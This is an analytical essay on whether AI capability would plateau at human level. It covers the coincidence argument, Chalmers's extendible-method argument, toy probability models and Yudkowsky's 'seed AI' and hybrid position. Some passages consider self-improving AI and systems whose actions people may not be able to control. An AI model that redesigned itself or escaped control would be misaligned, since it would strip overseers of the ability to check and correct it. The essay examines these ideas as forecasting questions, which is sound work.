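# Would AI Stop at Human-Level Intelligence? The Coincidence Argument, the Hybrid Position and Their Weak Points

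## What stopping at human level would mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have treated human intelligence as a goal since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched the field. Once AI reaches that goal, it might stay permanently at roughly the ability of a capable person, or it might keep improving until it far surpasses the best human experts. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress will "soon plateau near human level intelligence" or whether this is the start of systems that outdo whole organizations of people.

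The coincidence argument is a popular case against AI stopping at human level. According to this argument, nothing about machines makes the human level special, so it would be a strange coincidence if AI progress ended exactly there. On the hybrid position, human-level AI may be extremely hard to build, but human intelligence is still not a natural end point. Critics reply that brains may already be near a limit on intelligence, or that AI trained on human work may inherit human limits. Some of the disagreement arises only because writers on all sides use "human level" and "stop" loosely.

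### A band, not a point

The human range is the span of ability from weak human performers to the best, on one task or in general. In chess, for example, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts players between about 800 Elo (a beginner) and 2800 (a world champion). In one year's Putnam, a university math competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

Human level means performance within the range of human ability across most cognitive tasks. It has to be a range because "as good as a human" doesn't specify which human. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides this range by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. Its "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.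 People would ordinarily call a system at any of the first three levels human-level.

The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose to test AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The same math score could put a system above most of that sample and below nearly every working mathematician. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, concluding that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and amounts to a "sociological comparison". That seems right as a criticism of formal definitions, but it matters less here, since one can ask whether AI will stay inside a band without knowing its exact edges.

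Cost also makes "human-level" ambiguous. AI Impacts (2014) asked whether an AI that reproduces a person's work for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level, and separated "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". Someone worried about what such a system could do will care about the any-cost sense, while an economist counting jobs needs the human-cost sense.

And AI systems are uneven in ways that people are not. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure this by taking a model's score $x$ on a task, the human average $\mu$ and the human standard deviation $\sigma$, and computing

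$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

with extreme values clipped. In their worked example Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, comes out at 1.99 on a math competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles. If human scores follow a normal distribution, that is about the top 3 percent of expert performance on the math and the bottom 16 percent on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, comes out at 2.29 and 0.47, which is above average on both and still lopsided. Two tasks are far too few to rate a model, and the authors offer them only to illustrate the method. But they do show why "has it reached human level?" may have no single answer for a given system.

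AI Impacts concluded that, because of this unevenness, the first system at least as good as a person at *every* skill will already be far better than people at many of them. Defining "human-level" this strictly therefore puts the arrival of human-level AI very late, after most of the system's abilities exceed the human range. This is one reason to define human level by most tasks rather than all.

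### AGI, superintelligence and headroom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that reaches human level across all kinds of tasks, but definitions of that level differ. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks, and this report does the same. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's charter sets a considerably higher bar, requiring systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

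Because the bar for AGI is so movable, people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Academics had split over the question earlier in the year. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, partly because they held that AGI does not have to exceed human abilities. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that success on benchmarks (standardized tests for AI) does not by itself establish general intelligence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that both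 breadth and skill come in degrees, so any line is arbitrary, though human level is a natural place to draw one.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Stockfish beats everyone at chess, and AlphaFold beats everyone at predicting the shapes of proteins, but neither qualifies because each does only one task. A narrow lead over the best people isn't enough either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence, use "superhuman" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, and in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* they reserve "superintelligent" for AI that vastly outstrips them. Genewein and colleagues set an even higher standard, under which a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with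 the technology of 2010, and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. On any of these definitions, there is a wide gap between the best humans and superintelligence, and AI progress could conceivably end somewhere within it.

Headroom is the distance between human ability and the highest ability that physics and computation allow. Tic-tac-toe has none, since an ordinary adult can play perfectly. Checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, has a known ceiling, because no player can improve on perfect play. Chess programs already play well above the level of the human champion. Nobody has measured the headroom for general ability, and some philosophers doubt that intelligence has a single linear scale.

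### Four claims that come apart

People who argue over whether AI will stop at human level tend to run four claims together:

1. Minds well above human level are possible.
2. People can build AI at human level.
3. AI will go on improving past human level.
4. It will do so quickly.

Headroom is the claim that minds better than human ones are possible. Achievability is the question of whether people can build human-level AI and how much work it would take.

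Someone thinking about chess in 1950, the year Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play it, could accept that play above the world champion's level was possible, since champions make mistakes. She could still doubt that anyone would write a program of master strength, because nobody knew how masters saw what they saw on the board. If she gave up that doubt, she could expect programs to level off around master strength, on the theory that programmers could only put in what masters were able to tell them. If she gave up that view too, she could still expect every further gain to take a generation. Each of these positions is consistent with accepting that better play is possible. She would have been wrong about programs leveling off, but she could only have learned that from evidence about programs, not from the existence of better moves.

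Headroom and achievability are independent of each other, so the four claims do not form a strict sequence in which each depends on the one before. Someone could think that the human brain is about as good as minds get and also that engineers will match it. Progress past human level requires both headroom and achievability. Fast progress past human level requires all three of the other claims, which makes it the easiest of the four to doubt, but having good grounds to doubt it does not by itself give anyone a reason to expect progress to stop at human level.

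### Ways of stopping

A plateau is a lasting end, or near end, to gains in capability. Let $C(t)$ be the general ability of the best AI at time $t$, and let $H$ be the ability of the best humans. In a plateau at human level, $C(t)$ enters the human range and then stays below $H$ permanently.

Even if each year brings less progress than the year before, $C$ may still pass $H$. A curve that grows like $\log t$ keeps getting flatter but has no upper limit, so it eventually passes any fixed $H$. A curve that follows $L(1-e^{-t})$ flattens out toward a ceiling $L$, so if $L$ lies inside the human range, AI never rises above that range. The two curves can be hard to tell apart with only a few years of noisy data. A slowdown therefore tells a forecaster something about the next few years but rather little about how far AI will eventually get.

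AI could also stay within the human range for a long time before surpassing it, even without a slowdown, because steady progress takes a while to cross a wide range. *Four Phases of AGI*, an online essay, divides the path into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems. It treats these levels as blurry bands whose widths may differ greatly. It gives one possible schedule, with human-level systems from 2025 to 2028 and moderately superhuman ones until 2035, assuming that investment continues and no outside bottleneck intervenes. Society might also choose to stay at human level for longer, because human-level systems fit easily into an existing workforce.

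Finally, people might stop on purpose. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. A lasting ban would look just like a plateau on a graph, but AI could have advanced further, and would if the ban lapsed.

According to the coincidence argument, a permanent plateau within the human range is improbable unless something ties the limits of AI to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, accept that AI may run into limits and bottlenecks, and deny only that it will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". So someone can accept the argument and still expect a slowdown, or decades of roughly human-level AI. A deliberate halt is not a counterexample, because if governments chose to stop at human level, the stopping point would not be a coincidence.

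The argument also barely applies to plateaus at other levels. AI might stall before it reaches human level, which is a worry about whether human-level AI is achievable. Or it might stop moderately above the best humans, a view that *Four Phases of AGI* calls "Bounded Superhuman-ness" and distinguishes from the "Human Plateau".

A plateau at human level could apply to single AI systems or also to groups of them. Suppose individual systems stalled at the level of a competent professional, and their owners then ran a million copies in close coordination. If the group far exceeded the best humans at nearly everything, it would count as superintelligence on the definition above, even though no member of it did. Genewein and colleagues have such groups in mind when they call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least "when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations".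 A defender of the human plateau therefore has to say whether the limit also applies to groups, a claim that is much harder to defend.

The question has become practical for forecasters in 2026 because the best AI systems already exceed human ability on some tasks and fall short of it on others. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that the proof was still under scrutiny. Days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, while noting that human researchers still set the agenda. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, in El Cronista,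 reported the reply of AI researcher Yann LeCun that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. Since AI already surpasses humans on some tasks, a plateau at human level would have to mean that its weaker abilities improve to about human level while its superhuman ones stay few and narrow. A forecaster who expects this will plan mainly for lost jobs and cheap expert labor. One who expects progress to continue will expect superhuman ability to spread to other tasks, and must also plan for systems whose work people cannot check and whose actions they may not be able to control.

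## The argument that a stop at human level would be a coincidence

The coincidence argument is decades older than any AI that could seriously be called human-level. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He observed that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether people could build a machine equal to a human at all. If they could, he added in parentheses, there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He gave no argument for this. By 2008 he had shortened the claim to one line, saying that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly" (quoted in the online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us*).

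Vinge considered how progress might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of 1992 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and no machine would ever "wake up". Progress would stall below human level in this scenario, and his account of failure does not include a machine that reaches human level and stays there.

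Later writers supplied the reasons that Vinge left out. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote, as one step in a longer argument, that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound on intelligence. In *Four Background Claims* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, Soares compared a stop at human level to airplanes being unable to fly faster than birds. AISafety.info, a website that introduces those dangers to newcomers, calls humans "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". *The Problem*, a more recent statement of MIRI's views, gives as its first key point that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities.

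Several of these writers also believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI that surpasses its designers designs still better AI, and so on. The coincidence argument doesn't depend on this. If human engineers had to make every improvement themselves, over centuries, it would be just as odd for the improvements to stop at human level.

### The premises

Written out as a list, the argument is:

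1. AI will reach the human range.
2. Minds well above the human range are possible, so there is a lot of headroom.
3. Where AI progress ends is independent of where humans stand.
4. If the end point is independent of human ability, and most of the places where it could fall lie above the human range, then it probably does not fall inside that range.
5. So AI progress will probably not end inside the human range.

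The argument simply assumes premise 1, achievability. Premise 2 has a good deal of support, discussed below. Premise 4 follows from probability theory as long as the human range is narrow compared with the range above it. The argument depends most on premise 3, independence.

Independence means that the factors that end AI progress, such as the physics of chips or the limits of some algorithm, would end it at the same level if humans had evolved to be somewhat smarter or less smart. For example, a car's top speed depends on its engine, tires and air resistance, and would be the same if horses were slower. The independence premise could be false if smarter humans would also build better AI.

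AISafety.info mentions skyscrapers as an example of a technology that is much larger than the people who built it. A skyscraper's height depends on steel, wind, elevators and the price of land, not on the height of a person. But its doorways are slightly taller than a tall person, which isn't a coincidence, because builders make them for people to walk through. An architect could easily make a doorway ten times as high, so we can't predict where a technology will end up from headroom alone. The coincidence argument therefore depends on AI ability being like the height of the building rather than the height of its doorways.

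The main evidence that AI is like the height of the building is that nobody has found a link that clearly ties the limits of AI to humans. The online article *General intelligence* points out that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it easy to identify general ability with roughly human performance. The two might differ in a mind of a very different design, though one example can't establish that they do. *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes a stronger claim, calling human ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that evolution happened to create through things like the firing rate of neurons and the size of the skull. If that is right, human level is the result of facts about primates that have no obvious bearing on computers.

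Chalmers describes two positions an opponent could take. One is that humans are already as intelligent as any system could be, which denies headroom. The other is that higher intelligence is possible but people's capacity to create intelligence runs out exactly at human level, which denies independence. He thinks neither has much "antecedent plausibility", though he says both deserve to be on record. He also considers a view in between, on which humans are at a local maximum. On this view, better minds exist, but no easy path leads to them from minds like ours. He replies that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of paths through it, and that designers can leap to a promising region without passing through everything in between. One could add that AI developers do not have to start from a mind like ours.

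### Why there is probably room above humans

Natural selection produced the human brain under constraints that don't apply to engineers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and as *The Problem* notes, the canal can't get much wider before it interferes with walking upright. A brain also has to run on the energy its owner's metabolism can supply. And natural selection can only proceed through small changes that each leave a working animal, as Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). No animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. So evolution's failure to produce a better reasoner than humans is only weak evidence that better reasoners are impossible.

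Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives about 2.8 million years ago, according to *Four Background Claims*, and that is recent by the standards of natural selection. If selection had already reached the best possible design for a general reasoner, it would have done so almost as soon as it produced one that worked at all.

Computers have several advantages over brains, and the most obvious is speed. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, axons, the fibers that connect neurons, carry signals at 75 meters per second or slower. Signals in a machine can travel up to about four million times as fast, though that figure assumes the speed of light and real wires are somewhat slower. *The Problem* claims that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Neither number measures how much faster an AI would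 think, since one step of its reasoning can take billions of transistor operations. AISafety.info points out that a computer can do the same computation as a brain in a millionth of the time only if it applies a million times the computing power per second.

Even a much smaller speedup would matter. Soares thought that physics would allow a computer to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulated scientist would get through ten years of thinking in less than four days. One objection is that scientists spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which would not go any faster. Soares replied that researchers can speed up many experiments too, and he thought a team with a thousand times as long to think would almost certainly outperform the same team at normal speed.

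Whether a fast human-level mind counts as above human level depends on the definition. Chalmers stipulates that it doesn't, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and thought a mind of a better kind was the more important possibility. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Someone who defines superintelligence by results will rate a fast mind more highly, since finishing in four days what takes a human ten years is a large practical advantage. But there may be problems that a merely fast human could never solve, and showing that machines could solve them requires some reason to think that machines can reason better as well as faster.

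Here the writers point to other differences between brains and computers:

- **Depth.** A brain can't quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognizes a face in half a second has had time for roughly a hundred steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a great deal in parallel. A computer can do many things in parallel and also run very long chains of steps.
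- **Size and memory.** AISafety.info imagines an AI the size of a warehouse. *The Problem* notes that developers can sometimes multiply an AI's computing power by ten simply by hooking up ten times as many GPUs, the chips that run it, and that computers can have far larger working memories than people.
- **Copying.** Nobody can copy a trained surgeon. A company that has trained one AI model can run huge numbers of copies of it, since training takes so much computing power that the same machines suffice to run them all.
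- **Editing.** People have almost no access to the workings of their own brains, while an AI is software that its developers, or the AI itself, could change. AISafety.info concedes that this is hard with current systems, whose inner workings researchers understand poorly.

Not all of these are equally good evidence. Copying gives an AI company more workers rather than smarter ones, although a large enough group of workers may outperform any individual. Size helps only if an AI can use the extra computing power. The comparison with airplanes and cars is selective because it focuses on the respects in which machines do better. Soares notes that cars can't heal or reproduce, and MIRI concedes in *The Problem* that computers are currently far less energy efficient than brains. In an online discussion of *The Problem*, critics complained that it exaggerated how quickly AI overtakes people. One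 commenter agreed that the wording was hyperbolic and made a more modest version of the argument. The commenter wrote that many people mistakenly think skilled humans are near the top of the possible range in most domains, whereas specialized machines are almost always better than unaided humans *when* someone manages to build machines that do comparable work.

This modest version seems enough to establish some headroom. A system would be well above the human range if it were as good at mathematics as anyone who has ever lived, did arithmetic like a calculator, never forgot a paper and thought a thousand times faster than people do. Each of these abilities already exists in a person or a machine, and it is hard to see what law of nature would prevent one system from having all of them. It is much less clear how much further the headroom extends, and none of these sources measures it.

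### Chalmers's extendible methods

Even if much better minds are possible, developers might not be able to build them. Chalmers has an argument that developers who can reach human level will also be able to go past it. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An *extendible method* is a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent ones. The argument is then:

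1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will have the capacity to extend that method soon after.
3. Extending the method that produces AI will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, then absent defeaters, there will be AI+ soon after.

Defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in going further, or active efforts to prevent it, such as a deliberate halt. "Soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than the phrase "shortly thereafter" in Vinge's paper might suggest.

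Only some methods of creating intelligence are extendible. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior, has a similar problem. Past a certain point, making the emulation more accurate does not make it smarter than the original brain. Chalmers did expect programmers to be able to improve almost any hand-written program. He expected the same of machine learning, where developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training, and of artificial evolution, where they can improve how programs vary and compete.

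If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, Chalmers thinks it will help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated scientists on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. He therefore thinks premise 1 needs only a small change, to allow for a non-extendible method that soon leads to an extendible one.

Chalmers says that premises 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of an extendible method, leaving only premise 1 in question. But premise 3 needs more than that definition. He defines AI as starting at the level of an *average* human and AI+ as starting above the *best* human. An easy improvement to a method that produces average ability gives above-average ability, perhaps that of a competent engineer or a good club chess player. To get AI+, developers must be able to keep improving the method through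 the whole upper half of the human range. A method could be extendible in Chalmers's sense and still reach its limit at the level of a very good professional. To rule this out, one has to assume that a method's limit is unrelated to the level of the best humans, which is the independence premise again.

Emulation shows how independence could fail. Its results stay near human level because it copies humans, even if physics allows much better minds. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which Chalmers put on the extendible side. But developers train these systems partly on a great deal of human writing, and there may be an imitation ceiling, a limit on systems that learn to reproduce what humans write or do. If there is, more training of this sort would be like more accurate emulation. So it matters whether improving a method makes a system better at the task or only better at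 resembling people.

This argument does not depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, roughly the claim that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He uses that thesis only for the further step from AI+ to superintelligence.

### The probability of stopping in the band

The word "coincidence" suggests a low probability, and a toy model shows what that probability depends on. All the model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities they stand for.

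Suppose that a single scale measures general ability, and let $C$ be the level at which AI progress finally ends. The human range runs from $a$ to $b$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that progress ends below $x$. If AI does reach the bottom of the human range, then the probability that it ends up stopping inside that range is

$$P(a \le C < b \mid C \ge a) = \frac{F(b) - F(a)}{1 - F(a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that AI stops inside the human range. The denominator is the probability that it reaches that range, and dividing by it excludes the cases where AI stalls below human level.

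Suppose that $C$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that humans occupy the band from 4 to 4.5. Then $F(4) = 0.4$ and $F(4.5) = 0.45$, so the probability is $0.05 / 0.6$, or about 8 percent. The range from 4 to 10 contains twelve half-unit stretches, and the human band is one of them. Stopping there is as likely as stopping in any of the other eleven, and is improbable only because there are so many others.

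This result depends heavily on headroom. If the top of the scale is 5 rather than 10, then $F(4) = 0.8$ and $F(4.5) = 0.9$, and the probability of a stop at human level is $0.1/0.2$, or 50 percent, even though the human range is the same and the end point is still independent of it. The coincidence argument therefore can't show that there is headroom, because it relies on headroom as an input. The evidence for headroom has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the comparison of brains with computers. A wider human range also makes a stop at human level more likely. With the top back at 10, a range from 4 to 7 would also give 50 percent.

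The difficulty of reaching human level doesn't affect the answer, as long as it doesn't change how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI stalls somewhere below 4, and the other 10 percent is spread evenly from 4 to 10. If AI reaches 4, the chance that it stops in the human band is still one in twelve.

A more awkward problem is that the answer depends on the choice of scale. Someone could measure ability by $10^x$ instead of $x$, so that each step up the old scale multiplies ability by ten. The human band now runs from 10,000 to about 31,600, and the top of the scale is ten billion. If $C$ is equally likely to be anywhere on *this* scale, the probability of stopping in the human band is

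$$\frac{10^{4.5} - 10^{4}}{10^{10} - 10^{4}} \approx 0.000002$$

or about 2 in a million. The humans and the ceiling are the same as before, and the only difference is which quantity the forecaster spreads the probability over evenly. One can also push the answer the other way. Spreading the probability evenly over $1 - e^{-x}$, which makes higher end points progressively less likely, gives about 39 percent.

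The assumption that the end point is "equally likely to be anywhere" depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no neutral scale. Chalmers noticed a similar difficulty for the intelligence explosion. For any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so he restricted the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough. No one should therefore take the 8 percent, or the 2 in a million, as a real forecast. The coincidence argument still supports the claim that if a reasonable forecaster thinks most of the likely end points are far above humans, she should think a stop in the human range is unlikely.

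The model also ranks all minds on one scale, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the "linear model" of intelligence. Chalmers suggests avoiding this assumption by talking about particular capacities, such as programming, instead of intelligence in general. Anyone who did this would have to run the calculation separately for each capacity, and could get a high probability of a human-level stop for one and a low probability for another.

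### Adding a common cause

So far the model has assumed independence. To drop that assumption, let $c$ be the probability, given that AI reaches the human range, that some common cause makes progress end there. If there is no common cause, which has probability $1 - c$, the earlier calculation applies. With the top of the scale at 10, the total probability of a human-level stop is

$$c + (1 - c) \times 8\%$$

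If $c$ is 0.3, the total is about 36 percent, more than four times the figure without a common cause. The table shows the total for several values of $c$ under three of the last section's distributions for the end point.

| Probability of a common cause, $c$ | Top of scale at 10 | Top of scale at 5 | Even spread over $10^x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 50% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 55% | 10% |
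| 0.3 | 36% | 65% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 75% | 50% |

In the last column, where headroom is enormous, the total is practically equal to $c$, and adding more headroom would not lower it. So a defender of the coincidence argument can't win the debate by giving more examples of how much faster and larger computers could be than brains. Once both sides agree that there is a lot of room above humans, any remaining disagreement is about $c$.

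Vinge, Soares and Chalmers all wrote as though $c$ were small, but none of them gave a number. They spent much more effort on headroom than on common causes, which was understandable. Chalmers was writing about methods that nobody had yet made work, so he could say little about what might tie their results to humans. Now that developers have working methods, people can point to specific possible common causes, such as physical limits that brains may already be close to, or AI's reliance on human data, judges and designers.

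A forecaster estimating $c$ should not count the same consideration twice. If she thinks brains are near a physical limit, she can account for this by lowering the top of the scale or by raising $c$, but not both. She should also count only lasting causes, so a dependence on human data would not count if AI companies overcame it after ten years.

Finally, AI's arrival at human level may itself be evidence about $c$, depending on the kind of common cause. Suppose that beforehand she gives a common cause a 20 percent chance, and that without one AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching human level, as in the model with the top at 10. If the cause she has in mind is a physical limit just above human ability, it would not help AI reach that level, so AI's arrival leaves her estimate at 20 percent. If the cause is training on human work, it might pull AI up to human level as well as hold it there.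 If that made arrival certain, her estimate should rise to $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6)$, or about 29 percent.

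## The hybrid position that human level is hard to reach but not an end point

The coincidence argument assumes that AI will reach human level, which many people doubt. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) accepted much of this doubt but kept the argument. He took what he called a "hybrid position", that building a general intelligence would be extremely hard, but that once someone had built it, there was no reason for AI to stop at human level. He wrote the chapter for a book on AGI published in 2007.

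### Yudkowsky's chapter

Most of the chapter is about what makes AI hard. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialized parts that depend on each other like the organs of a body, so removing one can make the whole system fail rather than just make it less efficient. He blames the failures of early AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence, and advises researchers to assume that the problem is harder than it looks, even after they have allowed for this advice. He grants that human designers might face a barrier they cannot cross, although 750 megabytes of DNA are evidently enough to specify a brain.

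Part III assumes that somebody has at least partly succeeded and describes what happens afterward. Its subject is "seed AI", an AI built to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky divides the development of such a system into stages, which he calls epochs, in several ways. One list is based on who makes the improvements. At first the AI is no more help to its programmers than an ordinary software tool. Later it improves a few of its own components. Then it takes over a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. In the last stage on the list, both make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it.

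Another list goes by overall intelligence, and has three entries:

- Tool-level AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns in a single domain.
- Prehuman AI has some mind-like behavior, but its intelligence isn't a significant subset of human intelligence.
- Infrahuman AI has the same basic character as human intelligence and is substantially worse overall, though it may excel in a few domains. Yudkowsky's suggested test is whether people who talk to it recognize a mind on the other end.

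The obvious next entries are human-equivalent and "transhuman" AI. He leaves them off the list, saying that the field treated the subject as taboo, and discusses them in the next section.

He also tells skeptical readers that they can consider his reasons for distinguishing the epochs without accepting that AI will ever reach any of them. The chapter thus separates the question of whether AI can reach the stages from the question of what order they would come in. Similarly, a geologist can describe what would follow a volcanic eruption without predicting one.

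The hybrid position comes from a contrast between the attitudes of two professions. AI researchers, embarrassed by earlier promises, preferred not to discuss human-level AI, let alone anything beyond it. Evolutionary psychologists had learned to distrust any theory that puts humans at the summit of evolution. Yudkowsky points out that these attitudes are compatible. Even if general cognition is the hard research problem of the day, it can still be "ungrounded anthropocentrism" to expect that AI will "develop to a human level and then stop".

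Yudkowsky's main argument against a stop at human level starts from the fact that only a fairly intelligent species can wonder about the limits of intelligence. The first species to do so will find that it is the smartest thing in sight, and may be tempted to conclude that intelligence goes no higher. But it would see the same thing whether or not there was a limit nearby. If basic limits on intelligence do exist, he writes, it would be "an astonishing coincidence if they centered on the human level". Strictly, the point about the first species only removes one piece of evidence for a limit at human level and provides no evidence against one.

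He adds that even if human evolution had stagnated for a very long time, this would suggest a limit only for natural selection working on neurons, not for programmers working on transistors.

Yudkowsky offers little more than this in the text to defend the hybrid position. He says that its two halves are compatible and that he holds both, but he doesn't explain how the difficulty of reaching human level relates to the difficulty of going further. He also discusses stages in the development of one system. The "developmental epochs" in the history of AI as a whole, spent below, within or above the human range, are a reconstruction, as is the worked example below, which tests whether the two halves fit together.

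### The stronger claim in the same chapter

Yudkowsky went further than the hybrid position by claiming that AI would not spend "an extended period" in the human range. He also claimed that AI below human level and AI above it could both last, while human-equivalent AI could not. Someone could hold the hybrid position and reject these claims, because AI could stay at human level for a long time before surpassing it.

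His argument for the stronger claim borrows a term from the board game Go. A player captures a group of stones by filling all of its "liberties", the empty points next to it. For AI to reach human level and stay there, Yudkowsky says, all of its liberties, meaning its ways to improve, would have to be blocked at exactly that level. Developers could buy more hardware, write better algorithms, or give the system abilities that people lack, such as a sense for perceiving computer code as directly as people see shapes. Any one of these would be enough for it to improve further.

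How much this proves depends on whether the routes fail independently. If there are five routes and each has a 50 percent chance of being closed at human level, the chance that all five are closed is about 3 percent if they are independent. It is 50 percent if a single cause closes all of them or none, which is the common-cause problem again. The argument also doesn't account for how long a route takes. A Go player can use a liberty on the next move, but a route to better AI might be open and still take forty years, in which case AI would stay in the human range for an extended period with nothing blocked.

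Yudkowsky did have reasons to expect AI to improve quickly. Human ancestors took about five million years to go from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, while the capacity of the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, important in planning) grew sixfold relative to other primates. When he wrote, computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. He conceded that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. The comparison makes it hard to believe that AI will improve as slowly as brains did, but it gives no estimate of how long the software will take.

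### Max More's opposite view

Four years before he drafted the chapter, Yudkowsky argued about this with Max More, a philosopher and futurist. Their argument was part of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and everyone then argued for two weeks on a mailing list.

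Max More noticed that most people who heard Vinge's argument doubted that AI would reach human level, but those who accepted that it would had little trouble accepting the jump to superhuman AI. More himself had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that drastically superhuman thinkers would immediately follow.

More's best reason was that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He saw no reason to expect a machine of the same ability to do better. It might think faster, but a community of scientists can also do a lot of thinking by dividing it up. He thought speed would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about what intelligence is, so large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

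The failure of cognitive scientists to make people smarter is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can't rewire anyone's brain, while AI developers can change any part of their system. But More's point about ideas still holds, because being able to change everything doesn't help researchers much if they don't know what to change.

Like Yudkowsky in 2002, More expected AI to go beyond human level. He thought it would reach superintelligence at a pace that would be rapid by historical standards. But while Yudkowsky put the hard part before human level, More put a good deal of it after.

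Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he sent extracts from his reply to the mailing list under the title *Human AI to superhuman*. He first argued that a machine with every human ability would be more than human-level, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the program that beat him. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the answer from a search through a million moves.

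He then made a concession that is missing from the later chapter. He described an AI's development in terms of its intelligence, its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A more intelligent AI can make itself more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. If the gains shrink fast enough, the process stalls, and he wrote that it could stall "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". His reason was that all humans are at roughly the same level, so a universal bottleneck may lie there. He added that anyone guessing where AI will halt "could do worse" than to guess the level where every other intelligent being has halted.

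His answer was that humans never halted there in the relevant sense, because people don't redesign their own brains. Genes guide the brain's growth by a process nothing like human thought, so the level humans reached is weak evidence of where a mind that can redesign itself would get stuck.

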